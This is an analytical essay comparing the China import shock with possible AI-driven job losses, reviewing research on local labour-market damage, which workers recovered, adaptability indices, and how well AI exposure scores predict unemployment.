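Brazil's experience suggests that local damage can grow long after the initial shock. When the country cut its tariffs in the early 1990s, some regions faced much more new competition than others. Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak found that the effects on the harder-hit regions grew over time, and that manufacturing there kept declining well after the reform. Firms often benefit from having suppliers, customers and trained workers nearby. When some firms close, the location becomes less useful to the others, and more may close. If decline works this way, money that keeps a viable employer open early on may do more good than the same amount spent ten years later.

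Germany also bought far more from China than before, but it sold far more as well. According to Autor and colleagues, the United States exported $57 billion of goods to China in 2007 and imported $330 billion, so exports covered about 17% of imports. For eight other rich countries together, including Germany and Japan, exports covered about 75%.

According to Autor and colleagues, manufacturing job losses were smaller in Germany and Switzerland, where exports to China grew strongly, than in the United States and Britain. Japanese areas that specialized in industries with large import growth even gained jobs, thanks to exports and imported parts. Yet German workers in import-competing industries had slower earnings growth than comparable workers elsewhere in the economy. Gains and losses in a region can therefore roughly balance while some of its workers end up worse off. For AI, the comparable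 question would be whether places that lose office jobs also have firms that sell more because of AI.

### The dispute over the estimates

Other economists have challenged the American estimates. Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, collects many of the objections in *You Autor Know* (2025).

Winship thinks that even the original estimates show smaller losses than their reputation suggests. Suppose two commuting zones each have 200,000 people of working age and 20,000 manufacturing workers, but one is more exposed than 90% of zones and the other is more exposed than only 10%. The 2013 estimates imply that by 2007 the more exposed zone would have about 2,700 fewer manufacturing workers than the other, or about one in seven. A zone with median exposure would have only about 900 fewer. Winship doubts that losses of this size could have set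 off a populist revolt by themselves.

Several reworkings of the data make the effect smaller still:

- Jonathan Rothwell estimated the two periods separately. The effect came out 21% smaller for 2000–2007 and 63% smaller for the 1990s.
- Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel revised the statistical method and got an effect 55% smaller.
- Nicholas Bloom and co-authors corrected the industry codes, which reduced the effect by 23%. Using only the change from 1997 to 2007, two years with a full economic census and better business data, reduced it by 58%.

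But Autor, Dorn and Hanson found an effect nearly three times as large in a 2016 paper with two co-authors, when they measured exposure differently. The critics have mostly not combined one another's corrections, so nobody knows what estimate all the corrections together would produce.

Rothwell's result seems to depend on what else the calculation includes. When Autor and colleagues split the periods themselves in 2013, without controls for local conditions, they found a fall of 0.89 points per $1,000 of imports in the 1990s and 0.72 points after 2000, both close to the combined figure of 0.75. The revision by Borusyak and his co-authors is harder to dismiss, but the 2025 study, which builds on their framework, still finds the loss of one in seven manufacturing workers shown above. If the 55% reduction is correct, Winship's heavily exposed zone has about 1,200 fewer manufacturing workers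 instead of 2,700. That is a loss of one in sixteen, which is still serious for a factory town but well short of a collapse.

Bertrand (2021) questions how much of the overall decline in American manufacturing employment imports can explain, because the timing doesn't match well. Chinese imports rose smoothly during the 2000s, while manufacturing employment moved more with the business cycle. Winship adds that the share of working-age people in manufacturing fell by 1.9% a year from 1969 to 1999 and by 2.0% a year from 1999 to 2019, with no obvious break when imports surged.

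These national trends are evidence against blaming China for most of the decline of American manufacturing, but they are much weaker evidence about what happened in Hickory. Imports could have changed where factories closed without changing the national pace, and the places hit by Chinese imports had not been doing worse than others in the 1970s and 1980s. The smooth rise in imports is also compatible with sudden job losses, since a factory weakened by years of competition may stay open until a recession forces it to close. A warning system for AI would face the same difficulty if employers put off job cuts until the next downturn and then made them all at once.

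Critics also say the early studies missed gains elsewhere in the local economy. In slides for her *Comments on: On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Bertrand asks why the standard calculation leaves out exports to China. She also cites work by Wang and co-authors which suggests that the benefits of cheaper imported parts outweighed the job losses from competition. Bloom and his co-authors found that new service jobs more than made up for lost manufacturing jobs within the same commuting zones. Magyari found that manufacturing firms more exposed to Chinese imports added manufacturing jobs relative to other firms, because cheaper imports cut their costs and they moved staff into less exposed lines of business.

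The 2025 study partly agrees with the critics, since it also finds that gains in other jobs eventually exceeded the losses in factory jobs. But Bloom and his co-authors find that this had happened by 2007, while Autor and colleagues find that it happened only after 2010. Bloom's group also found that about 40% of the shift from manufacturing to other work took place inside firms, for instance when a company closed a factory in one area and expanded its offices in another. Autor and colleagues reply that few of the original factory workers can have moved with those jobs, because their records show little such movement.

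The most important objection is that comparing places cannot show how many jobs the country lost. If cheap Chinese parts helped manufacturers everywhere, employment would rise in exposed and unexposed zones alike, and the comparison would miss that gain. Autor and colleagues did publish a national estimate in 2013, of 982,000 manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2007. They said the estimate assumed that imports reduced the total number of jobs as well as shifting them between places, and defended this by pointing to the large trade deficit with China. AEI rejects the assumption. Winship cites work by Feenstra, Ma and Xu in which growing exports to China offset much of the loss from imports, perhaps all of it, and notes that Vietnam or automation might have taken some of the jobs anyway. In 2025, Autor and colleagues described their own results as relative effects.

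The national total therefore remains unsettled, but the evidence for local losses is stronger. Most reanalyses still find that exposed places lost manufacturing jobs relative to others, though perhaps only half as many as the 2013 study implied. An exception is a paper by Chaisemartin and Lei, whose estimates are too imprecise to show even whether the effect was positive or negative. The claim that exposed places never replaced the lost jobs has not held up, but the original workers generally did not fill the new ones.

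### What a local monitor should count

In a town exposed to import competition, many of the people who lost work in the early 2000s could still be worse off even when accurate figures suggested that the town had recovered. The unemployment rate would have looked normal by 2017, and the number of jobs would have pointed to a recovery by 2019. Few people were leaving, which officials might have taken as a sign that residents were content.

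The employment rate is a better guide than the unemployment rate because it takes account of residents who have stopped looking for work. But newcomers affect it too. If 50 nurses with jobs move to a town, its employment rate rises even if none of the former factory workers has found a job.

To avoid this, a monitor can choose a group of people at the start and follow them wherever they go. Autor and colleagues followed everyone who worked in manufacturing in 2000. By 2019, the employment rate of workers from exposed places had mostly caught up with that of manufacturing workers from elsewhere, but more of them had ended up in low-paying industries. So the monitor should record earnings as well as employment. States already collect the necessary data for unemployment insurance. A state that started tracking a group today would not have to wait twenty years for a result, since the first gaps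 in employment appeared within a few years of the surge in imports.

### How AI losses could become local

To show that AI was doing the same kind of local damage, researchers would need to find that employment rates fell further in places where employers had replaced more work with AI, and that those places were not already falling behind before the technology spread. Layoffs in a city with many exposed jobs would not be enough. The 2013 study's check on the 1970s and 1980s is a good model for testing whether places were already falling behind.

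To resemble the China shock, job losses from AI would have to spread to people whose own work AI cannot do. Suppose an insurer closes a large claims office in a mid-sized city. If restaurants, shops and building firms there also cut jobs, while similar businesses in comparable cities do not, the shock has spread to the local economy. Fewer people moving to the city would be another sign. If the former claims staff soon find comparable work, either in the city or by moving away, the resemblance to the China shock is weak. Whether the damage lasts would become clear only some years after the spread of AI had slowed.

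Comparing places could also miss the harm entirely. Winship objected that such comparisons leave out gains shared by every place. They leave out shared losses too. If AI removed 3% of jobs in every commuting zone, a study like those that revealed the China shock would show no effect. The more evenly AI exposure is spread, the more a monitor needs national figures and comparisons between occupations as well as local data.

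## Which workers lost most

Import competition caused lasting earnings losses for low-paid workers but almost none for well-paid workers in the same industries. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) traced how this happened by following individual workers through Social Security records from 1992 to 2007. Many of the jobs AI could affect are well paid, so it matters why well-paid workers recovered then and whether they could do so the same way now.

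### Sixteen years of earnings records

The main sample contains 508,129 people, drawn from a random 1% of American workers. They were 22 to 49 years old in 1992 and had worked steadily, earning at least the equivalent of 1,600 hours at the minimum wage in each of the previous four years. About 106,000 of them worked in manufacturing. The study measured each person's exposure by the growth in Chinese imports in the industry where they worked in 1991, even if they later moved to another industry.

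The study then compared two manufacturing workers of similar age, earnings history and type of employer. One started in an industry at the 75th percentile of exposure among manufacturing workers, where Chinese imports grew by 7.3% of the American market. The other started in an industry at the 25th percentile, where imports grew by 0.6%. Over sixteen years, the more exposed worker earned less in total, by an amount equal to 46% of initial annual pay.

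Most of this loss came from earning about 2.6% less in each year with a job. Very little came from whole years without work, since the time workers spent in such years rose by only about two weeks. The records don't include hours or spells of unemployment within a year, so the lower earnings could reflect lower wages, shorter hours or some months out of work. Federal disability benefits replaced about 5% of the loss. Autor and his co-authors checked workers in the same industries between 1976 and 1991, before the imports surged, and found no significant loss.

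Workers' industry mattered more than where they lived. From 1994 to 2007, working in a more exposed industry cost a manufacturing worker about 40% of a year's pay, while living in a more exposed commuting zone cost about 20%. The gap exists partly because exposure varied much more between industries than between places. Even so, a warning system that flags only towns would miss furniture workers in towns with few other furniture jobs.

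Losses also differed greatly by initial pay. The table splits workers into thirds by their pay before the shock, relative to others their age. It shows how much more or less the more exposed worker in each third earned from each kind of employer over the sixteen years, as a percentage of one year's initial pay.

| Earnings from | Lowest-paid third | Middle third | Best-paid third |
|---|---|---|---|
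| Original employer | −59 | −57 | −61 |
| Other manufacturers | +6 | +18 | +15 |
| Employers outside manufacturing or in an unrecorded industry | −69 | −28 | +45 |
| All employers (rounded) | −122 | −66 | −1 |

All three pay groups lost about the same amount at their original employer, so the difference in their total losses came from what they earned elsewhere. The best-paid third made up nearly all of the loss at other employers, mostly outside manufacturing. The lowest-paid third lost even more outside manufacturing than at their original employer, because exposed workers who moved there earned less per year than comparable workers from other industries. The estimate for the best-paid third is imprecise and could also fit a loss of about a quarter of a year's pay, but that is still far less than the 1.2 years of pay the lowest-paid third lost.

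### Early leavers and late stayers

Autor and colleagues found that better-paid workers tended to leave firms exposed to imports before mass layoffs, whereas lower-paid workers were more likely to leave during them. Exposure significantly raised only departures before a mass layoff among the best-paid third of workers, while it significantly raised departures during one among the lowest-paid. It shortened the time the best-paid spent with their original employer by about six months, compared with three to four months for everyone else.

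The study presumes that more of the early departures were voluntary, but Social Security records don't show who resigned. If the presumption is right, well-paid workers could look for a new job while still employed, and did not have to compete with hundreds of laid-off colleagues. It would also explain why studies of mass layoffs had found similar losses at all skill levels. Those studies include only people who stayed long enough to be laid off, so they miss the well-paid workers who left earlier.

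Lower-paid workers often went from one threatened factory to another. In 2007, the trade exposure of workers' original and current industries still had a correlation of 0.43. The correlation would have been 0.17 if everyone had left manufacturing the first time they changed employers. Autor and his co-authors suggest that factories had paid low-wage workers more than they could earn elsewhere, so a worker might reasonably take a pay cut at another factory rather than leave for a shop or restaurant. Few workers at any pay level responded by moving to another region.

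Departures of well-paid workers might be an earlier sign of trouble than layoffs. Because workers also quit more often in booms, an early-warning system would need to look for firms or occupations that well-paid workers are leaving at unusual rates while similar employers keep theirs.

### Long service protects workers until the layoff

Workers who had been with their employer for less than five years in 1991 lost about a year's pay to import competition, while those with longer service lost about 12% of a year's pay. Workers under 36 did only slightly worse than older ones, and that difference could be due to chance, so youth doesn't explain the gap. People who had worked part-time, intermittently or for very low pay also fared worse. When the study added 372,000 of them, the estimated loss of years in paid work rose by 60%, and the estimated extra time spent living mainly on disability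 benefits rose by 160%.

Research on layoffs appears to contradict the result for long-serving workers. In *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan examined people in Washington State who claimed unemployment insurance in 1991. Four years after losing their jobs, those who had been with their employer for about one and a half to three years earned 10% less than before. The loss was 23% for those with three to six years' service and 30% for those with more than six.

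A layoff is costly for long-serving workers partly because much of what they have learned about their employer's products, processes and people is worth little elsewhere. Many companies also fill their better jobs by promoting from within, so a supervisor who loses a job may have to start again near the bottom of another firm. Some companies pay more for seniority itself. Jacobson and colleagues add that changing industry makes the loss larger, because skills specific to the old industry lose their value too.

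The two findings are compatible if long service makes a layoff less likely but the resulting pay cut larger. Suppose a factory lays off 30% of its newcomers, who lose 10% of their pay, and 5% of its veterans, who lose 30%. The average loss is 3% across all newcomers and 1.5% across all veterans, even though laid-off veterans lose more. If the factory closes, everyone is laid off and the veterans lose more on average. The difference in layoff risk is probably not the whole explanation, since newcomers in the trade study also earned much less per year in their later jobs.

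An employer that uses AI to shrink a team gradually might spare its senior staff, but one that eliminates the whole team would expose them to the largest losses. An early-warning system therefore needs to record whether a company is cutting a few positions or closing an entire function.

### Would AI reverse the pattern?

AI-exposed workers have more education and better pay than import-exposed workers had, so most of them would be able to recover if the pattern from the China shock repeated. Evidence from earlier technologies is less reassuring. *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (Papanikolaou, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which Papanikolaou and three co-authors matched the text of patents to job descriptions and followed the earnings of individual American workers between 1980 and 2010.

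Technologies that replaced routine work reduced the earnings of graduates and non-graduates alike, in offices as well as factories. Other technologies made workers more productive and increased employment in the occupations that used them. Newcomers to those occupations earned more, but many existing workers earned less, especially if they were older or better paid than their peers. Most of this decline in earnings came from people who lost their jobs and took a large pay cut. Papanikolaou suggests that their high pay had depended on expertise that the new technology made less useful and that they couldn't easily use elsewhere.

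This is the best evidence that AI could reverse the pattern, but those workers were well paid compared with others in the same occupation and industry, so they would include a bookkeeper who earned more than most bookkeepers. The trade study compared pay across the whole workforce. Both results could hold for AI if lawyers generally recover better than clerks while the most experienced people in each occupation lose more than their colleagues. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the clearest employment declines in exposed occupations so far are among young workers, which doesn't fit a simple account of newcomers replacing experienced workers.

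Workers who lose a job in a declining occupation also fare somewhat worse than other displaced workers. Goldman Sachs researchers followed more than 20,000 Americans in long-running surveys. Fortune (2026) reports that workers displaced from occupations hit by technology took about a month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers, and had earnings losses more than 3% larger. The main reason was that they moved into less skilled work. These average losses are fairly modest, but these people were looking for work when technology was shrinking only some occupations.

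### An index of capacity to adapt

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to identify which exposed workers would cope best after losing a job. They scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the American workforce, on four characteristics:

- **Savings:** the typical worker's wealth, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt.
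- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that employ many people or are likely to grow.
- **Local jobs:** how many jobs per square mile there are in the areas where its workers live.
- **Age:** the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

They put the four measures on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights and ranked each occupation against the rest of the workforce. A score of 75 means the average worker in the occupation has more capacity to adapt than 75% of American workers. For AI exposure, they used the same task ratings as Ozimek and his colleagues, but gave half weight to tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software.

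Exposure to AI and capacity to adapt to job loss tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity. Marketing managers, financial analysts and web designers have capacity scores of 99 or 100. Another 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the workforce, have high exposure and capacity scores in the lowest quarter. About five million of them are general office clerks, secretaries or medical secretaries. Women make up 86% of the 6.1 million (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*).

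The figure of 6.1 million is sensitive to the cutoff. Receptionists, insurance claims clerks and tax preparers all score 30, just above the cutoff of 25. Raising it to 30 would add them and interpreters, about 1.3 million people in all. The general pattern depends less on such choices. Manning and Aguirre found clerical workers at the bottom and a positive correlation under many other ways of building the index.

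Highly exposed workers score well mostly because they have savings and live near many jobs. Exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with local job density, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings help people through a layoff. Danish households that lost a job cut their spending by only 30% of the lost income, and half of the money they used to cushion the loss came from ready savings. There is much less evidence that savings lead to a better job. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search longer but did not noticeably raise their next wage.

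The index leaves out education because it isn't clear that education protects people after a layoff. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which American graduates lost 20% of their wages after a layoff, compared with 3% for people who had not finished high school. Swedish research, however, found smaller losses among the better educated. Degrees may have helped workers in the China shock mainly by letting them leave before the layoffs, an effect that studies of people already laid off cannot detect.

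Papanikolaou objects to the equal weights and would prefer to base them on evidence of how much each characteristic protects workers. He also points out that the index ignores home equity, which makes up most of many households' savings. The score is an average for an occupation, so a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco gets the same score as a 56-year-old one who has spent a whole career at one small company, although the older worker would probably find it much harder to recover.

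### When similar jobs shrink together

All of these protections depend on workers having suitable jobs to move to. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from local job losses, and that the index works best when related occupations remain stable. If AI cuts jobs in several related occupations at once, they expect the number of available jobs to matter more than a worker's own characteristics.

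The index makes this problem hard to see because its measure of transferable skills averages how similar other jobs are to the worker's own, without counting how many of those jobs remain. For example, a clerk might be able to move into office jobs with a similarity of 0.9 or an equal number of other jobs with a similarity of 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If half of the office jobs, the clerk's best options, disappear, the average falls only to 0.63. If half of both kinds disappear, it stays at 0.7. The final score also ranks workers against each other, so it cannot fall for everyone even if everyone's prospects get worse.

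Living in a large city might also help workers less after AI job loss than after a plant closure. When a plant closes, workers in dense labour markets are less likely to need to change occupation, because another local employer often needs the same skills. That advantage shrinks if AI cuts the same jobs at every local employer. Savings would still pay the rent, but they would cover a smaller share of a longer job search.

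Well-paid workers hit by the China shock made up about three-quarters of what they lost at their original employer by working outside manufacturing, but the study doesn't cover which occupations they entered. Some probably took office or professional jobs of the kind that AI now affects. If so, their recovery is weak evidence that an accountant displaced by AI could recover by moving to another office job. The accountant might be more like the low-paid factory worker who moved to another trade-exposed factory. Electricians, firefighters and health technicians have low AI exposure and good capacity scores, but an accountant would need to train for those jobs.

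Retraining may keep unemployment low as AI spreads, but workers can still lose a lot of pay. *Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, models twenty years in which AI exposure rises ninefold, the cost of adopting AI falls by 90% and the data it uses go out of date far more slowly. In the model, long-run unemployment stays below 6.5% because workers retrain. In the trade study, exposed factory workers worked nearly as many years as others but still lost almost half a year's pay.

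Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) quotes research by Benjamin Hyman and co-authors on retraining programmes for displaced workers with relatively low incomes. Training raised the earnings of AI-exposed workers, and their gains were only 25% smaller than those of other workers. Those who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. The gains came mainly from recent years when employers were short of staff, so training might help much less if many exposed occupations were cutting jobs at the same time.

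### Adding vulnerability to a warning

A warning system that ranked occupations only by AI exposure would put marketing managers, at 60%, ahead of general office clerks, at 50%. But marketing managers have a capacity score of 100 and clerks a score of 22. There are also 2.5 million clerks and only 385,000 marketing managers. If 5% of each group lost their jobs, 125,000 clerks and about 19,000 managers would need new ones, and the clerks would probably have more trouble finding them. So officials need to know how much harm a job loss would do as well as how likely it is. The capacity index addresses only the harm, and neither it nor an exposure score predicts who will lose a job.

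Vulnerable workers are spread widely across the country, with few concentrations like Hickory. The occupations of the 6.1 million make up between 2.4% and 6.9% of jobs in each American metropolitan or smaller urban area, and between 3.1% and 5.2% in 90% of these areas. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. An official could use the index to decide which occupations and workers to watch, but it provides little basis for watching only a few towns.

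The re-employment rate that the Bureau of Labor Statistics highlights for displaced workers leaves out people who had held their jobs for less than three years. They make up more than half of displaced workers, and workers with short service were among those who lost most from import competition. The rate also barely changed between the last two surveys, even though far fewer of those back in full-time work had regained their old pay.

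To find out whether AI reverses the pattern, researchers would need to repeat the trade study by occupation. They could start with everyone who worked in an exposed occupation before employers adopted AI widely, including people who later resigned or stayed, and compare them with similar workers in less exposed occupations. The data would have to show each person's initial pay, education, age and length of service, as well as when they left, how long they were out of work, what occupation they entered and what they earned. Social Security records alone would not be enough, because in the trade study they showed a worker's industry but not education, hours or short spells of unemployment.

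If well-paid workers again left before the layoffs and their earnings kept pace with the comparison group's, job losses from AI would be following the pattern of the China shock. If they found work but still earned much less than the comparison group, especially after moving to less skilled occupations, the advantages that protected them in the China shock would not have protected them from AI. Researchers could test the capacity index in the same data by checking whether people in high-scoring occupations found work faster and took smaller pay cuts than clerks did. The most informative cases would be cities or years in which several related occupations shrank together.

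## Whether AI exposure scores predict job loss

An exposure score is useful for a warning only if the occupations it ranks highest later lose more jobs than others. Economists have checked several scores against unemployment claims, household surveys and employment counts. Individually, the scores mostly predicted job loss poorly. Exposed occupations weakened from 2022, but much of the weakening began before ChatGPT's release. The poor predictions are partly due to how researchers build the scores.

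### Rating what a language model could do

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scores of potential exposure that Ozimek's comparison and most later research use. The scores are based on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of about 19,000 tasks in 1,016 occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time a person needs without making the result worse, 0.5 if the model could do so only with extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. For example, an occupation with four tasks scored 1, two scored 0.5 and four scored 0 has a score of (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.5.

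That example weights all tasks equally, but the published occupation scores usually give double weight to tasks that O*NET lists as core to the job. If the four tasks that count as 1 were the only core tasks, the score would rise to 9 ÷ 14, or 0.64.

The share of American workers with over half their tasks exposed to AI depends heavily on how one counts tasks that need extra software. It is about 3% when those tasks are excluded, about 19% when they count half, and as much as 49% when they count in full.

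The ratings are also subjective. Eloundou and her co-authors rated some activities themselves and hired people experienced in reviewing language models to rate the rest, so few raters had firsthand knowledge of the occupations. They often saw only a general activity, such as carrying out a financial transaction, even though a casino cashier does this by handing over money and an online merchant does it at a computer.

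An early version of GPT-4 also rated the tasks. It agreed with the human raters in 81% of cases on whether a model alone could halve the time a task takes. They would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because both put only about 15% of tasks in the group where a model could. The figures imply that GPT-4 included only about a third of the tasks that people had put in that group. The two sets of ratings agree better when averaged over whole occupations.

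Even a perfect exposure rating would not predict what happens to the worker, because Eloundou and her co-authors deliberately did not separate tasks in which AI helps people from tasks in which it replaces them. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the jobs will disappear, or that each worker has a 50% chance of losing their job.

### Adding records of actual use

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic introduced a measure of observed exposure, which draws on records of how people use the company's model, Claude. A task counts as covered if a model could speed it up, according to the Eloundou ratings, and the records show that people use Claude for it enough at work. A covered task gets a weight of 1 if Claude automates it and 0.5 if Claude assists a person. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, based on the share of time workers spend on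 each. If workers spend half their time on a task that Claude automates, a fifth on one where it assists, and the rest on tasks with no recorded use, the occupation's score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Observed exposure is much lower than potential exposure. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry workers scored 67%. About 30% of workers were in occupations with no measurable coverage, such as cooks and lifeguards.

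The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, released in August 2026, combine three sets of potential exposure scores, including Eloundou's, with two measures of observed use, from Anthropic and from Microsoft's Copilot. The Bureau ranked 831 occupations on each, then took each occupation's median rank for potential exposure and its median rank for observed use. It used a clustering algorithm to sort the occupations into four groups, from low to very high.

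The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its AI-exposure categories do not forecast employment, estimate how many workers AI will replace, or give the probability that employers will adopt it. The categories only rank occupations against one another, so they cannot show whether the overall danger is rising. They can help officials choose which occupations to watch, and California's employment department is working to combine such measures with its own data, according to *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*.

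The Bureau's own projections show that an occupation can be highly exposed to AI without being expected to lose jobs. TechInformed reports that the Bureau expects computer and mathematical employment to grow by 7% between 2025 and 2035, compared with nearly 4% for all occupations. This is weak evidence that programmers are safe, because the Bureau assumes technology will progress much as it has in the past and adjusts for AI only where the evidence is convincing, as *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains.

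### Imports that had arrived, and automation that might

Trade exposure was a more reliable measure than potential AI exposure because it used imports that had already reached American shops and factories. A 1990 equivalent of potential AI exposure would have been a list of goods that Chinese factories might one day make cheaply. It could have included furniture and toys, but also many products that China never exported in large quantities.

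Observed AI exposure is closer to an import figure, but it is a less direct measure of competition. An imported sofa competes directly with a sofa made in Hickory. A conversation with Claude may help a lawyer serve more clients, or it may let a shop owner draft a contract without a lawyer. In the second case, the lawyer may have lost a fee, or the shop owner may never have intended to hire one. The usage records match conversations to tasks but do not show whether the user works in the occupation.

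Trade researchers could also compare American imports with imports in other rich countries to separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of American demand. An exposure score provides no similar comparison, so a study that relates the score to employment has to rule out other causes in another way, such as by comparing the years before and after the technology spread.

### The offshoring forecast

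Economists have ranked occupations by a technological threat before, with poor results. In 2007 many feared that the internet would let employers move office work abroad. Blinder (2007) ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily their work could be moved, and estimated that 22 to 29% of American jobs were potentially offshorable or would be within a decade or two. The ranking depended on whether the work had to happen in a particular place and whether its quality would suffer at a distance. Like Eloundou's raters, Blinder assessed what was technically possible and did not estimate how many jobs would actually leave.

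*Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek 2019) compared Blinder's offshorability ranking with later employment in 414 occupations and found no relationship between offshorability and job growth. Of 26 occupations that Blinder had called highly offshorable, 15 grew and 11 shrank. Together they lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years, according to press coverage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019). Data entry jobs declined, as the ranking would suggest, but the number of actuaries kept growing.

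Working from home increased most in the occupations with the highest offshoring scores. Blinder correctly identified much of the work that could be done outside the office, but employers often had Americans do it from home instead of moving it abroad.

Offshoring could still have eliminated jobs despite Ozimek's result, because the offshorable occupations might otherwise have grown faster than the rest. The result also covers only the first ten years of a forecast that allowed up to twenty. But an official who had used the 2007 ranking to decide whom to retrain would have spent much of the money on people in growing occupations.

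### Ten years of unemployment records

*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) is the most extensive test of exposure scores against job loss. It uses monthly records from state unemployment offices from 2010 to 2020, which show the last occupation of everyone receiving benefits. The paper calculates unemployment risk for each occupation group in each state by dividing the number of recipients by the number of recipients plus employed workers. If 300 former office workers in a state receive benefits and 9,700 people have office jobs there, the risk is 3%.

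Individual scores predicted this risk poorly. The best one, a 2016 measure of automation risk, accounted for 10.7% of the variation across occupations, states and months. Frey and Osborne's 2013 measure accounted for about 0.1%. The scores were also only weakly related to each other. On average, one score explained only about 11% of the variation in another.

A combination of scores did much better, accounting for 29.8% of the variation. Frank, Ahn and Moro then built a model using education, skills, state, year and season, which accounted for 57.4%. Adding the exposure scores raised this to 75.5%. They interpret the improvement as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, and recommend that policymakers not rely on any one score.

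The advice is sound, but the result is less informative about AI than the title suggests. The combined model includes scores for computer use, routine manual work and robots, as well as the Eloundou score for language models, which hardly anyone used at work before 2020. In that model, occupations more exposed to language models had slightly lower unemployment risk. The scores may therefore reflect lasting differences between kinds of work, such as the regular winter layoffs in construction.

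Frank, Ahn and Moro's model still performed well when they tested it on data they had left out of the calculation. But they held back a tenth of the observations at a time, not the later years. If a model is fitted to the number of Ohio construction workers who claimed benefits in most months of 2014, estimating the remaining months is fairly easy. An official in 2014 would have needed a forecast for 2015 and 2016.

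The study's more useful finding is that an occupation's share of employment had a correlation of only −0.13 with its unemployment risk. Among computer workers in Nebraska, the two rose together. Employers can hire people with new skills while laying off others in the same occupation, so many workers can lose their jobs even when an occupation is growing.

### Did AI cause the weakness after 2022?

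A follow-up paper, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), extended the unemployment records to October 2025. Workers in occupations exposed to language models normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than others. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, and in some quarters between 2023 and 2025 it disappeared. Risk in the most exposed occupations had already been rising for months when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and it levelled off afterwards, as the technology was spreading. The pattern was similar when Anthropic's records of Claude use replaced potential exposure as the measure.

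Rising interest rates are another possible explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, which seems to have hurt exposed occupations more than others. Exposure to language models appeared to have a large effect after the launch of ChatGPT, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when Frank and his co-authors accounted for interest rates. They also mention the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology and a tax change that made it more expensive to employ software developers.

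This is strong evidence that the damage didn't begin with ChatGPT's launch, but it can't rule out a smaller effect of AI. Interest rates rose and then stayed high during much of the period when language models spread, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Computer workers' unemployment risk did rise after the launch in a few states, including California and Washington. Unemployment records also miss graduates who have never had a job, and payroll data point to a sharper decline among young workers.

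The pandemic creates a similar problem, because the end of a temporary boom can look like job loss from AI. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) examines American workers from 2015 to 2024 and at first finds that employment fell in exposed occupations after 2022. But these occupations had gained jobs in 2020 and 2021, when professional work could continue from home. Without those two years in the data, the estimated effect is close to zero and statistically insignificant.

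Different scores can also give different answers for the same workers. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, tried five scores for the Economic Innovation Group. On their main score, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points between 2022 and early 2025 among the most exposed fifth of workers, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were not leaving the labour force or moving to less exposed occupations more often than before. Two of the other scores, both based on a language model's ratings of tasks, showed unemployment rising by about 0.2 or 0.3 points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else.

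Eckhardt and Goldschlag studied an early period, when only about 9% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The most exposed workers also had more education than the least exposed, who include dancers and construction helpers, so the two groups could have fared differently for many reasons besides AI.

Anthropic's own test, published in March 2026, compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with workers who had none. The gap between their unemployment rates had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT. However, the survey could only detect a change of about one percentage point or more. A quarter of a workforce of 160 million is 40 million people, so AI could have put nearly 400,000 of them out of work without the test clearly showing it.

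Massenkoff and McCrory found a possible effect in hiring. From 2024, workers aged 22 to 25 became less likely to start a job in a highly exposed occupation, while their entry into unexposed occupations held steady at about 2% a month. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, their rate of entry into exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022. The result is barely statistically significant, and some of those who didn't enter exposed jobs may have stayed in their old jobs or returned to education. Workers over 25 showed no such decline. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, an exposure score can fail to predict layoffs even where AI has reduced the demand for labour.

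The economist Gad Levanon (2026) compared two exposure indexes with employment changes up to 2025. If exposure led to job loss, the correlations should have been clearly negative, but they were +0.28 and +0.05. Clerical and sales employment had fallen sharply while many professional and managerial occupations grew, although the indexes rate much professional work as at least as exposed as clerical work. Levanon concludes that a study that finds no effect may have used a bad measure. That is a fair warning, but the clerical decline doesn't prove that AI is destroying jobs, since computers had been reducing office work for decades.

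### Why exposed occupations may keep their jobs

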